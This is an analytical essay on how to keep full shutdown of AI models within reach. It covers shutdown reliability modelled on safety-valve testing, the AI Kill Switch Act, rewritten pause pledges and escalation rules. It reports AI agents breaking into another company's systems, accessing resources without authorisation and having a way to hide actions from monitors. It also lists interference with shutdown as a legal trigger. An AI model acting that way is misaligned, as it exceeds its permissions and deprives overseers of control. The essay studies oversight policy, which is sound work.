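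In OpenAI's defence, a capable attacker will usually find some flaw, so a rule that kept training paused until nobody could find one might stop it permanently. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI also says it contained the September incident, in which the model gained only limited access.

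Independent evidence on the repairs is incomplete. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, both of which had investigated the July attack, published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The company has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the break-in at Hugging Face was not an isolated case.

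The evidence favours the first reading for the period before the attack and, more weakly, for the restart in August. The second reading is right about the measures OpenAI took between 20 July and the restart. In September, OpenAI imposed a wider pause than in August after what appears to have been a much smaller incident. This weakens the opponents' case in one respect, because the earlier partial measures had not made OpenAI unwilling to take a larger step. But a pause in training and internal use does not cut off paying customers, and OpenAI might have hesitated longer if it had needed to withdraw a public product.

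## How the ability to shut down decays

When OpenAI shut down its research models in July 2026, staff found that they had missed a version, which was still running. Organisations rarely stop a model completely, so gaps like this can go unnoticed until an emergency. Opponents of graduated restrictions fear that the gaps will multiply if milder measures replace shutdown. Engineers who maintain emergency valves in oil and chemical plants have the same problem and use a simple method to estimate how likely an unused safety function is to fail.

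### Failure on demand

An emergency valve may stay open for years and then have to close once. If it sticks, nobody notices until someone tries to close it. Suppose hidden faults arise at a rate of λ per year, and staff test the valve every T years and repair whatever they find. The average probability that the valve fails when someone needs it is then approximately

λT/2

The probability is close to zero just after a test and rises to about λT just before the next, so the average is half of λT. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, takes the formula from BS EN 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems.

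A full test usually means stopping the plant. Operators therefore add partial tests, in which they close the valve by perhaps a fifth and open it again. This can reveal a stuck valve, but it can't show that the valve would close completely. If partial tests every t years reveal a share k of the faults, and full tests every T years reveal the rest, the average probability of failure becomes

kλt/2 + (1 − k)λT/2

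Rausand and Lundteigen give this version for a single valve in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*. The table applies both formulas to an invented shutdown procedure that develops 0.1 hidden faults a year, or one every ten years.

| Tests | Calculation | Average probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Full test every five years | 0.1 × 5 / 2 | 0.25 |
| Full test every five years, plus monthly partial tests that reveal 60% of faults | 0.6 × 0.1 × (1/12) / 2 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 5 / 2 | 0.10 |
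| Full test every year | 0.1 × 1 / 2 | 0.05 |

If imposing a milder restriction works like a partial test, supporters can point out that regular use cuts the probability of failure from 25 to 10 per cent, but opponents can reply that yearly full tests alone would halve it again. More frequent partial tests would not achieve the same reduction, because almost all of the remaining 10 per cent comes from faults that only a full test can reveal. In HSE's own example, partial tests every three months cut a valve's probability of failure from 0.032 to 0.015, but even hourly tests could not bring it below 0.014.

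A cap on requests exercises the monitoring, the staff on call and the software that admits users. It doesn't show whether the company knows where every copy of the model is running, whether business partners would stop their copies when told, or whether the service would restart properly afterwards. The 60 per cent in the example is a guess at how much of a shutdown the milder measures exercise, and the share could be much lower.

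### Where the comparison with valves is loose

The simple formula assumes a perfect test, which takes place under the same conditions as a real emergency, reveals every hidden fault and introduces no new ones. It also assumes that repairs leave the equipment as good as new. Rausand and Lundteigen call these assumptions unrealistic even for ordinary equipment, though sometimes close enough to be useful.

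Software does not wear out as the equipment in an industrial plant does. A shutdown procedure that worked last year fails this year because someone has changed the system, perhaps by adding a data centre or giving a partner its own copy of the model. Faults therefore depend more on the number of changes than on the passage of time, and a company that changes its systems every day may need to test far more often than a plant does. Backups also offer less protection, since two servers running the same faulty script will fail together.

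People are even harder to test. An announced afternoon drill does not show whether the person on call at three in the morning knows who may authorise a shutdown. Staff who passed the last drill may also have left the company.

The approximation is accurate only for small probabilities, and the exact average for a full test every five years is about 0.21 rather than 0.25. HSE restricts the formula to functions that operators need no more than once a year. It also advises that emergencies should be much rarer than full tests, because otherwise an emergency is likely to reveal the fault before a test does. OpenAI stopped or paused some of its work in July, August and September 2026, which is too often for the formula. The example is therefore useful for comparing ways of testing, but not for predicting how often a real company would fail.

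### The missing shutdown drill

No AI developer appears to have publicly reported a drill in which it completely withdrew a major model that customers were using. The June 2026 withdrawal proved that a developer can switch off a hosted model in an evening, but one success is weak evidence of reliability. A single attempt would have a 75 per cent chance of success even if the failure rate were 25 per cent, compared with 95 per cent if the failure rate were 5 per cent. Ten successes in a row would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of that is about 6 per cent at the higher failure rate and 60 per cent at the lower one.

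The closest published evidence comes from a survey in which the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, asked companies which emergency capabilities they had. Zhipu AI and xAI both reported that within the previous year they had successfully tested rolling a model back to an earlier version worldwide, and had also tested rapidly limiting what a model could do. OpenAI cited a real case, in which it withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering. None of the three reported a live emergency drill in the previous year, although OpenAI described formal response plans and staff on call.

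The questionnaire offered no option for withdrawing a model. Returning to an earlier version leaves customers with a working product, so it is closer to a partial test of shutdown than a full one. The answers are also self-reported and date from July 2025. Developers do retire old models completely, but usually after giving customers notice, so retirement doesn't test whether they can withdraw a model in an emergency.

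Officials can also lose practice, or the powers that would let them get it. In January 2025 the Trump administration rescinded an executive order under which the Commerce Department was to collect the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* lists that scheme among the tools meant to reveal the kind of risk officials faced in June 2026. The scheme ended because the government changed, not because a milder measure had succeeded.

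The people who would manage an emergency seem to worry more about institutions than technology. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed national security practitioners between April and July 2026. They saw the largest gaps in defence as speed of response, legal frameworks and coordination. The survey asked for opinions about AI threats in general, so it is only indirect evidence about shutdown. It is consistent with the 2003 blackout, when operators had the authority to cut load but no simulator training for emergencies.

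### Customers who can't do without the model

Even a shutdown procedure that works perfectly can be too costly to use. In the threshold model, customers' dependence raises C, the cost of shutdown. With C at 100 and the milder restriction available, the developer shuts the model down when the probability of harm passes 22.5 per cent. If C doubles to 200, the threshold rises to 47.5 per cent. Once C passes 410, the developer never shuts the model down, even if harm is certain, because the restriction always costs less. With C at 410, a developer without the restriction would still shut the model down if the probability of harm passed 41 per cent.

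Growing dependence therefore does more to rule out shutdown when a milder option exists. On these numbers, the restriction is the better choice once C is that high. Any mistake came earlier, when the developer let customers become so dependent without arranging a substitute.

Dependence can build up quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced an alliance that makes Claude available to every employee of the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, more than 276,000 people, though many of them may hardly use it. Allied governments are a clearer case of dependence. According to Just Security, many were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems when the June order cut off foreign users.

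An occasional, visible shutdown may instead reduce customers' dependence on a single supplier. After the order, the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau wrote that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight", and customers who share that fear have a reason to find a second supplier. A rate limit that most customers barely notice gives them much less reason, so milder measures might preserve their dependence. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

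### A ban on vendors' off switches

A powerful customer can also demand that the developer give up its ability to intervene. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security users to ensure that no company or adversary is able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. According to Fudan University, President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June 2026, a week before the order against Anthropic's models.

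The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* takes this to mean that vendors may not disable a model unless the government agrees. The original sentence is ambiguous because the words about approval directly follow "materially modify" and may not apply to disabling. If they don't, vendors must have no off switch, even one for use only with permission. On either reading, the clause concerns what a vendor is able to do, so a promise not to use the switch would probably not be enough.

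The stated reason is to protect troops. The memorandum calls for tools available "when they matter most" and a supply chain that nobody can cut off during a conflict, and it says earlier administrations allowed dangerous dependence on single vendors. These are serious concerns, since a model that stopped working during an operation could lead to deaths. Fudan University also cites an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that links the clause to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year.

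The government keeps its own control. The memorandum requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. But the developer may well be the first to learn of a dangerous fault, and it would then have to persuade an agency to act, possibly during an operation. If the developer shut the system down for everyone else, the military's copies might also keep running.

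Just Security points out that the same government's June order, issued a week later, made Anthropic do to allied governments what the memorandum says no vendor should be able to do to the United States.

NSPM-11 is poor evidence that mild measures crowd out severe ones, because it also covers degrading and modifying a system and so takes away filters and rate limits along with shutdown. If the Council on Foreign Relations is right about its origin, however, a mild restriction helped lead to it. The Pentagon dispute began over Anthropic's limits on how the military could use Claude, and use limits are one of the milder deployment corrections. The government responded by trying to remove vendors' control altogether. Those limits were terms of sale rather than a response to a faulty model, so a temporary safety restriction might not provoke the same reaction.

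### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company can also rewrite its commitment to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the commitment in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023. Anthropic promised to completely pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise mainly concerned new models and did not commit Anthropic to withdrawing one that customers were already using.

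Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February and made that promise depend on competitors. Anthropic now says it will delay development and deployment in two situations:

- It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. The delay ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay until its own protection is at least as good.

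Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened. In a post explaining the change, it adds that its capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the higher requirements would be very hard, and perhaps impossible, for one company to meet alone. It says it could have kept the old structure by defining those requirements to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

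Both supporters and opponents of graduated restrictions can cite this episode. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as replacing a "binary trigger" with more flexible responses, which is close to what opponents fear. Supporters can answer that the binary trigger failed, as they would expect, because its consequence was too drastic for a company to accept on unclear evidence. Anthropic says that when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it added the required safeguards anyway. By its own account, then, it carried out the milder commitment under uncertainty but rewrote the severe one before it was tested.

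In a less noticed change, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* left "internal safety procedures for incident scenarios" out of its seven governance measures. Version 2.2 had listed them among its governance commitments. Anthropic may well still have such procedures, since it deals with some legal requirements in separate documents.

Other companies have moved in the same direction. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) found that nine of twelve developers' policies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that by July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The institute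 wants a pause and chose the reviewers, but Anthropic's own documents confirm the finding about Anthropic.

A company can weaken its written commitment without becoming less willing to stop. OpenAI paused training in August and September 2026, soon after the reviewers criticised it. But those pauses followed security failures, whereas the old pledges were meant to stop development before anything went wrong.

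### Do graduated restrictions cause the decay?

A successful model attracts more customers, more misuse and more competition. It therefore tends to have more restrictions, customers who depend on it more, and a developer under more commercial pressure to break its promises, even if the restrictions cause neither the dependence nor the pressure. If companies that use many milder measures are bad at shutting models down, that alone would not show that the measures are the reason.

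Testing in industrial plants suggests one way partial measures could do real damage. Rausand and Lundteigen observe that operators introduce partial tests either to improve safety, by keeping the same interval between full tests, or to save money, by lengthening it. In the earlier example, a company that added monthly partial tests could lengthen the interval from five years to about twelve before the probability of failure returned to 0.25. If it waited longer than that, it would be less able to shut down than if it had never introduced partial tests. If it stopped full tests, the faults that partial tests miss would keep accumulating.

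Dated records of full shutdown tests, from before and after a company adopted milder measures, would be good evidence. If the tests became rarer and staff wrote in internal documents that the milder measures were the reason, opponents of graduated restrictions would have a strong case. If the tests continued as before, the restrictions would probably be helping. Developers do not seem to publish such records, and some may not run full tests at all.

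Researchers studying dependence would need to find cases in which a developer restricted a model that it would otherwise have withdrawn, then check whether customers became more reliant on it. They can study rewritten commitments by examining the reasons that companies and governments give for them. Neither Anthropic nor the White House said that milder measures had made stopping unnecessary. The stated reasons, which may be incomplete, have so far been competition, unclear evidence and military need.

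A developer could also run an experiment by randomly assigning the teams behind a few dozen similar internal services to three groups. One group would practise only partial restrictions, another would also practise full shutdowns, and the third would have no drills. Six months later, the developer would order every team, without warning, to shut down its service. Comparing the first and third groups would show whether practising partial restrictions helps teams or slows them down by giving them the wrong habits. Because internal services have no paying customers, the experiment would measure the effect of lost practice but not the reluctance that comes with dependence.

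## Rules that keep full shutdown within reach

American officials have shown that they can get a hosted model taken offline, but they have no agreed rules for deciding when to do it. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over such models and no coherent legal framework for using it. A law could set those rules, and it could also make developers keep a shutdown procedure in working order. Anyone drafting one has four choices to make:

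- whether the authority may skip rungs;
- whether some triggers take effect automatically;
- what happens when a deadline passes without a decision;
- whether the authority starts with mild measures and climbs, or suspends the model first and restores it in stages.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act requires

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would administer it through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

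Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring these companies to maintain the ability to:

- stop the system from processing requests;
- end users' access;
- suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

The bill does not itself require most milder measures. The Secretary only has to "consider" requiring a graduated framework, which could include slowing the system, disabling a capability or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. A press release from Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), describes the ability to throttle a system as a requirement, but the bill lists throttling only among the measures to consider.

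The bill therefore guarantees the severe measure and leaves most of the mild ones to later rules, which is the reverse of what opponents of graduated restrictions fear. One exception is the power to suspend a use pattern, which might, for example, let a company block every request for code that attacks a known vulnerability while the rest of the service continues.

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives lets the Secretary order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident" after determining that a covered incident has occurred. It does not require milder steps first, so the Secretary could go straight to shutdown. The word "immediacy" gives the Secretary a reason to choose a severe measure when harm is spreading quickly. Unlike the two supply-chain statutes in the Anthropic cases, the bill doesn't require a written finding that less intrusive measures are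 unavailable. A court would probably still expect the Secretary to explain why an obvious alternative was not enough.

The company must preserve the model's weights, so an ordered shutdown stays reversible. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but asking does not suspend the order. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, so one could remain in force until the Secretary or a court ended it.

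### Triggers that come late

The Secretary can issue an order only after a covered incident. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. If the damage stood at $1 million when someone noticed it and doubled every six hours, it would take about 40 hours to reach $100 million, and the Secretary could not act on this ground until then.

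Other grounds require no damage. They include interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding the system's actions from a monitor, and loss of control, meaning the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. A model that hid a harmless action from its monitor could therefore trigger a shutdown order, while a jailbreak that gave thousands of attackers a working weapon might not trigger one until they had used it.

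If the Secretary adopted the graduated framework, it would apply earlier, on "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. Companies would then have tools for early action, but the Secretary would have no emergency power to make them use those tools. Congress could close this gap by letting the Secretary issue short-term orders on the same evidence.

The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The exclusion may not cover such a break-in, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have broken into another company's systems are no longer in one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could argue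 that the whole episode was exempt. A clearer version would exempt only incidents whose effects stay inside the test.

The bill also doesn't require drills. The only check it expressly provides for comes after the Secretary has issued an order and the company has confirmed compliance. The first full test of a company's shutdown procedure could therefore be a real emergency. CISA might add drills through its rules, or recommend them in the voluntary shutdown standards it would have to publish within 180 days.

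### Critics and prospects

Some critics think the required shutdown capability is itself dangerous. The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares it to a 1993 encryption chip that the National Security Agency designed to give the government access to private communications. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let others exploit that access. The article argues that a mandatory switch would likewise add a point of failure to systems that banks, power grids and water companies rely on. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) also warns of new risks to infrastructure and favors rules on testing, secure design and resilience instead.

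The comparison with the chip is weak in one respect, because the bill does not give the government a switch of its own, and companies that host their models can already turn them off, as Anthropic did in June. An attacker who could forge an order or take over the shutdown controls would still be a serious threat, and the danger grows as more essential services depend on the model. The bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but does not repeat this requirement for emergency orders.

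CyberScoop also objects that CISA would have too much discretion, and that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous a system is. Both objections have some merit. The Secretary would update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, and a dangerous model from a company with $400 million in revenue would not be covered unless the Secretary changed those definitions.

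Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, criticize lawmakers' kill switch proposals more broadly, as dangerously unclear about who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is clearest about who would use it, since it names the Secretary and the officials to consult. It is vaguer about what an order would shut off when several products share one model, and whether a shutdown is justified depends largely on the word "proportionate".

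In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. One option was to attach it to the annual defence bill. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the defence bill, all about chip exports.

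The prospects may be better in the new Congress. Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership as his party takes control of both chambers. Moran will help lead a new cross-party group on AI safety (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring lists mandatory kill switches among the ideas with support in both parties, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

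### Matching the measure to the danger

Rasser wants Congress to create a separate agency that would review the security of advanced models, usually for 30 days before release. The response to a problem would depend on how serious it was:

| Danger | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| A moderate increase in what misusers can do | Conditions on deployment, narrower access and more detailed logs |
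| A high-risk capability whose safeguards users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required repairs |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, a classified review and escalation to other agencies |

Each step corresponds to a different level of danger, so the agency could start at the highest step. Rasser doesn't list full shutdown among the responses, though an emergency order could presumably include it.

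For a credible and acute threat, the agency would carry out a 72-hour emergency review, issue a temporary order, and publish a written determination within 30 days. In answer to the objection that nobody can evaluate a model in 72 hours, Rasser says reviewers would only have to check one specific claim against results they already held from the review before release.

A bigger difficulty is that the temporary order in Rasser's scheme comes after the emergency review. If harm doubled every six hours and the developer did nothing, the harm would grow 4,096-fold before the agency imposed its first measure. Congress could avoid this by letting the agency impose a provisional measure when the review opens.

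Maldonado would begin even more gently, with a confidential warning and time to fix the problem. If that failed, regulators could require extra safeguards around the dangerous behaviour or limit the most capable models to approved users. Developers would get written notice, a chance to respond and a right of appeal.

This proposal comes closest to requiring milder steps first, but it makes an exception for a "credible risk of catastrophic harm". The effect of that exception depends largely on who decides that it applies, and how quickly. Maldonado suggests a common scale for rating jailbreaks, like the one security researchers use for software flaws, so that "severe risk" has a consistent technical meaning. This would make it much easier to write rules for skipping the milder steps.

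Another of Maldonado's conditions could slow the government down. Before restricting a hosted American model, the government would have to show that the dangerous capability was not already available in released or foreign models. This would prevent pointless restrictions, but testing every plausible substitute could take weeks. A capability can also be more dangerous in a cheap, popular product than in an obscure model that few people can run. The condition is better suited to deciding whether to keep a restriction than whether to start one.

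### When a deadline passes

In Rasser's proposal, an order lapses if the government misses a deadline. The government always bears the burden of proof, and no restriction lasts without an independently checked finding and a written determination. These rules protect developers and customers from an official who restricts a model "until further notice" and then does nothing.

A model could return to service just because the reviewers were busy. By Rasser's own account, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would provide the new agency's technical staff, has about 30 employees and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year. With too few reviewers, two emergencies in the same week could let one order lapse before anyone has judged the model safe. A developer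 could also benefit from answering the agency's questions slowly.

Congress could instead write a rule under which a missed deadline triggers the next, more severe measure. Developers would then gain nothing by stalling, but officials might, because an agency could shut a model down by not reviewing its file. A court would also probably object to a severe measure that nobody had justified.

It makes more sense for the consequence to depend on who missed the deadline. If a developer fails to deliver a repair plan, the restriction should tighten. If the agency fails to finish its review, the restriction could continue for a short fixed period while the case goes automatically to a judge, who could lift the restriction. The mining law in *Hodel* similarly combined quick review with orders that lapse.

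### Automatic triggers for weak banks

American bank regulators have worked with automatic triggers since the early 1990s. According to GAO's *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996), the banking crisis of the 1980s cost the deposit insurance funds more than an estimated $125 billion. Regulators already had a range of enforcement measures but preferred to work informally with banks. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half the cases, the regulators' efforts neither improved the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying causes.

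Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which bases the measures a bank faces on how much capital it has to absorb losses. The U.S. Code sorts banks into five categories, from well capitalized to critically undercapitalized. No bank may pay dividends if doing so would leave it undercapitalized. A bank that falls into that category must stop growing and needs approval to open branches or enter new lines of business. It generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital.

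If the bank misses that deadline or does not carry out the plan, the regulator must take at least one of several harsher measures, which include forcing the bank to sell shares, limiting the interest it pays and dismissing its managers. Once a bank is critically undercapitalized, the regulator generally has 90 days to take it over or close it, unless it documents why another course would be better. The U.S. Code sets the same period for credit unions.

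Regulators have deadlines too, and should generally decide on a bank's plan within 60 days. If they are late, the limits on the bank's growth stay in place until they accept a plan. The law sets a minimum response for each category, but regulators can skip steps and use the harsher measures on any undercapitalized bank if they consider them necessary.

Prompt corrective action did not end delay. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reviewed it after more than 300 banks had failed since the start of the financial crisis, costing the insurance fund almost $60 billion. Every bank that went through the process because of low capital and then failed caused a loss to the fund. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never been through it.

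The main problem was that the automatic measures were triggered by low capital. Bad loans and poor management usually appear well before they reduce a bank's capital, and by the time capital is low the bank may be beyond saving. Regulators were free to act earlier but did so inconsistently. More than 80 per cent of the failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, for more than a year on average. In many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the automatic measures applied or the bank failed.

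The regime may still have been useful despite these figures. GAO studied losses from banks that failed, so the figures leave out any bank that raised capital in time to survive. Regulators told GAO that the regime did encourage banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. We also can't know how regulators would have behaved in 2008 without the 1991 law. There is much better evidence that an automatic trigger cannot make up for a late measurement.

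GAO recommended that regulators consider adding triggers based on warning signs other than capital, and found in its tests that asset quality and liquidity were important predictors of failure. The regulators considered such triggers but did not adopt them, according to regreport.info's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023). Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, although its last annual accounts had shown plenty of capital. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) notes that as early as 2018 supervisors had identified numerous concerns there and at Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend, but had issued no enforcement actions. GAO has since asked Congress to consider requiring triggers that don't depend on capital.

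The AI Kill Switch Act's threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million has the same weakness as a capital ratio, because it measures damage that has already happened. An earlier trigger could use the test of 20 known methods of misuse. If 13 or more still worked after the developer's repair, the next restriction would apply without further debate. Someone other than the developer would have to choose the methods and run the test.

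### Suspending first

When harm could happen quickly, an authority could reverse the usual order by suspending the model at the first serious alarm and then restoring access in stages, perhaps to testers first, then to approved organisations, and finally to the public. Under this rule, restrictions could not replace a shutdown because the shutdown would already have happened.

Suspending a model first and then loosening restrictions in stages would also shift the burden of proof to the developer, who would have to justify each looser measure. The model would stay out of service while doubts remained. When an authority instead tightens restrictions step by step, it must justify each measure, and the model stays in service if the evidence is unclear. Loosening in stages also provides some evidence, because a small group of approved users can reveal faults that tests in isolation would miss.

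The return of Mythos 5 in June 2026 is the closest AI example, but officials had not planned the stages or published the conditions for return. A rule that requires suspension first would need to state those conditions in advance, or the suspension could last as long as the two sides disagreed.

The main drawback of always starting with a complete suspension is that officials may wait for stronger evidence before acting, which is the hesitation that milder measures are meant to overcome. Repeated false alarms would make this worse, because customers would lose service each time and staff might become reluctant to report their suspicions. The rule is therefore easier to defend for dangers that grow quickly or cannot be undone, and for suspensions short enough that officials will order them.

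### One alarm under four rules

An invented incident shows what each rule costs. An alarm suggests that a model is causing harm that doubles every six hours, but there is a 90 per cent chance that the alarm is false. The other assumptions are:

- A review takes 72 hours and settles the question.
- Each day of suspension costs 10 and each day of restriction costs 1, whether or not the danger is real.
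- Restrictions halve the growth rate, so that harm doubles every 12 hours.
- Suspension stops the harm completely.
- The authority must make a written finding within 48 hours. Under two of the rules, missing this deadline changes the measure.

The example counts only costs and harm between the alarm and the end of the review. The last three columns give the expected total if the harm done before a real alarm is 1, 5 or 20.

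| Rule | Growth of a real harm | Cost of disruption | Total if harm starts at 1 | Total if harm starts at 5 | Total if harm starts at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb through three restrictions, one a day | 64 times | 3 | 9.3 | 34.5 | 129 |
| Restrict, then lapse at 48 hours | 256 times | 2 | 27.5 | 129.5 | 512 |
| Restrict, then suspend at 48 hours | 16 times | 12 | 13.5 | 19.5 | 42 |
| Suspend at once | None | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

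For example, if the authority tightens restrictions step by step, a real harm that starts at 5 grows to 320, an increase of 315. There is a 10 per cent chance that the harm is real, so the expected increase is 31.5. The restrictions themselves add a loss of 3.

Climbing leads to the smallest loss when the harm starts small, and escalating at the missed deadline does so in the middle column. Suspending at once leads to the smallest loss when the harm starts at 20, even though nine out of ten suspensions would be unnecessary. Lapsing leads to the smallest loss only if the harm starts below about 0.05.

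The ranking depends most on whether the restrictions slow the harm. Under the original assumptions, suspending at once ranks first if the harm starts above 12. Cutting the chance of a false alarm from 90 to 50 per cent lowers that threshold to 2.4. If the restrictions don't slow the harm at all, the threshold falls to 0.7, and suspension ranks first in every column. An authority that has never tested its restrictions therefore doesn't know which rule to follow.

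Restoring the model in stages makes suspension more attractive. If approved organisations could safely regain access after one day, and this halved the daily cost from then on, the total would fall from 30 to 20. Suspending at once would then cost least if the harm started above about 5.

A faster review would help more than changing the rule. If the review took 24 hours, the authority would finish before the deadline. With the harm starting at 5, the total would be 2.5 for restricting and 10 for suspending. Restricting would still have the lower total if the harm started at 20, provided the restrictions worked. This supports Rasser's case for funding reviewers before an emergency.

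The example understates the value of the lapse rule because it assumes that the authority always finishes its review. If officials suspended a model and then lost interest, 30 days of suspension would cause a loss of 300, and nine times out of ten the model would have been harmless. An expiry date limits that loss. It should fall well after a competent review would have ended, so that neglected suspensions end but a dangerous model doesn't return to service during the investigation.
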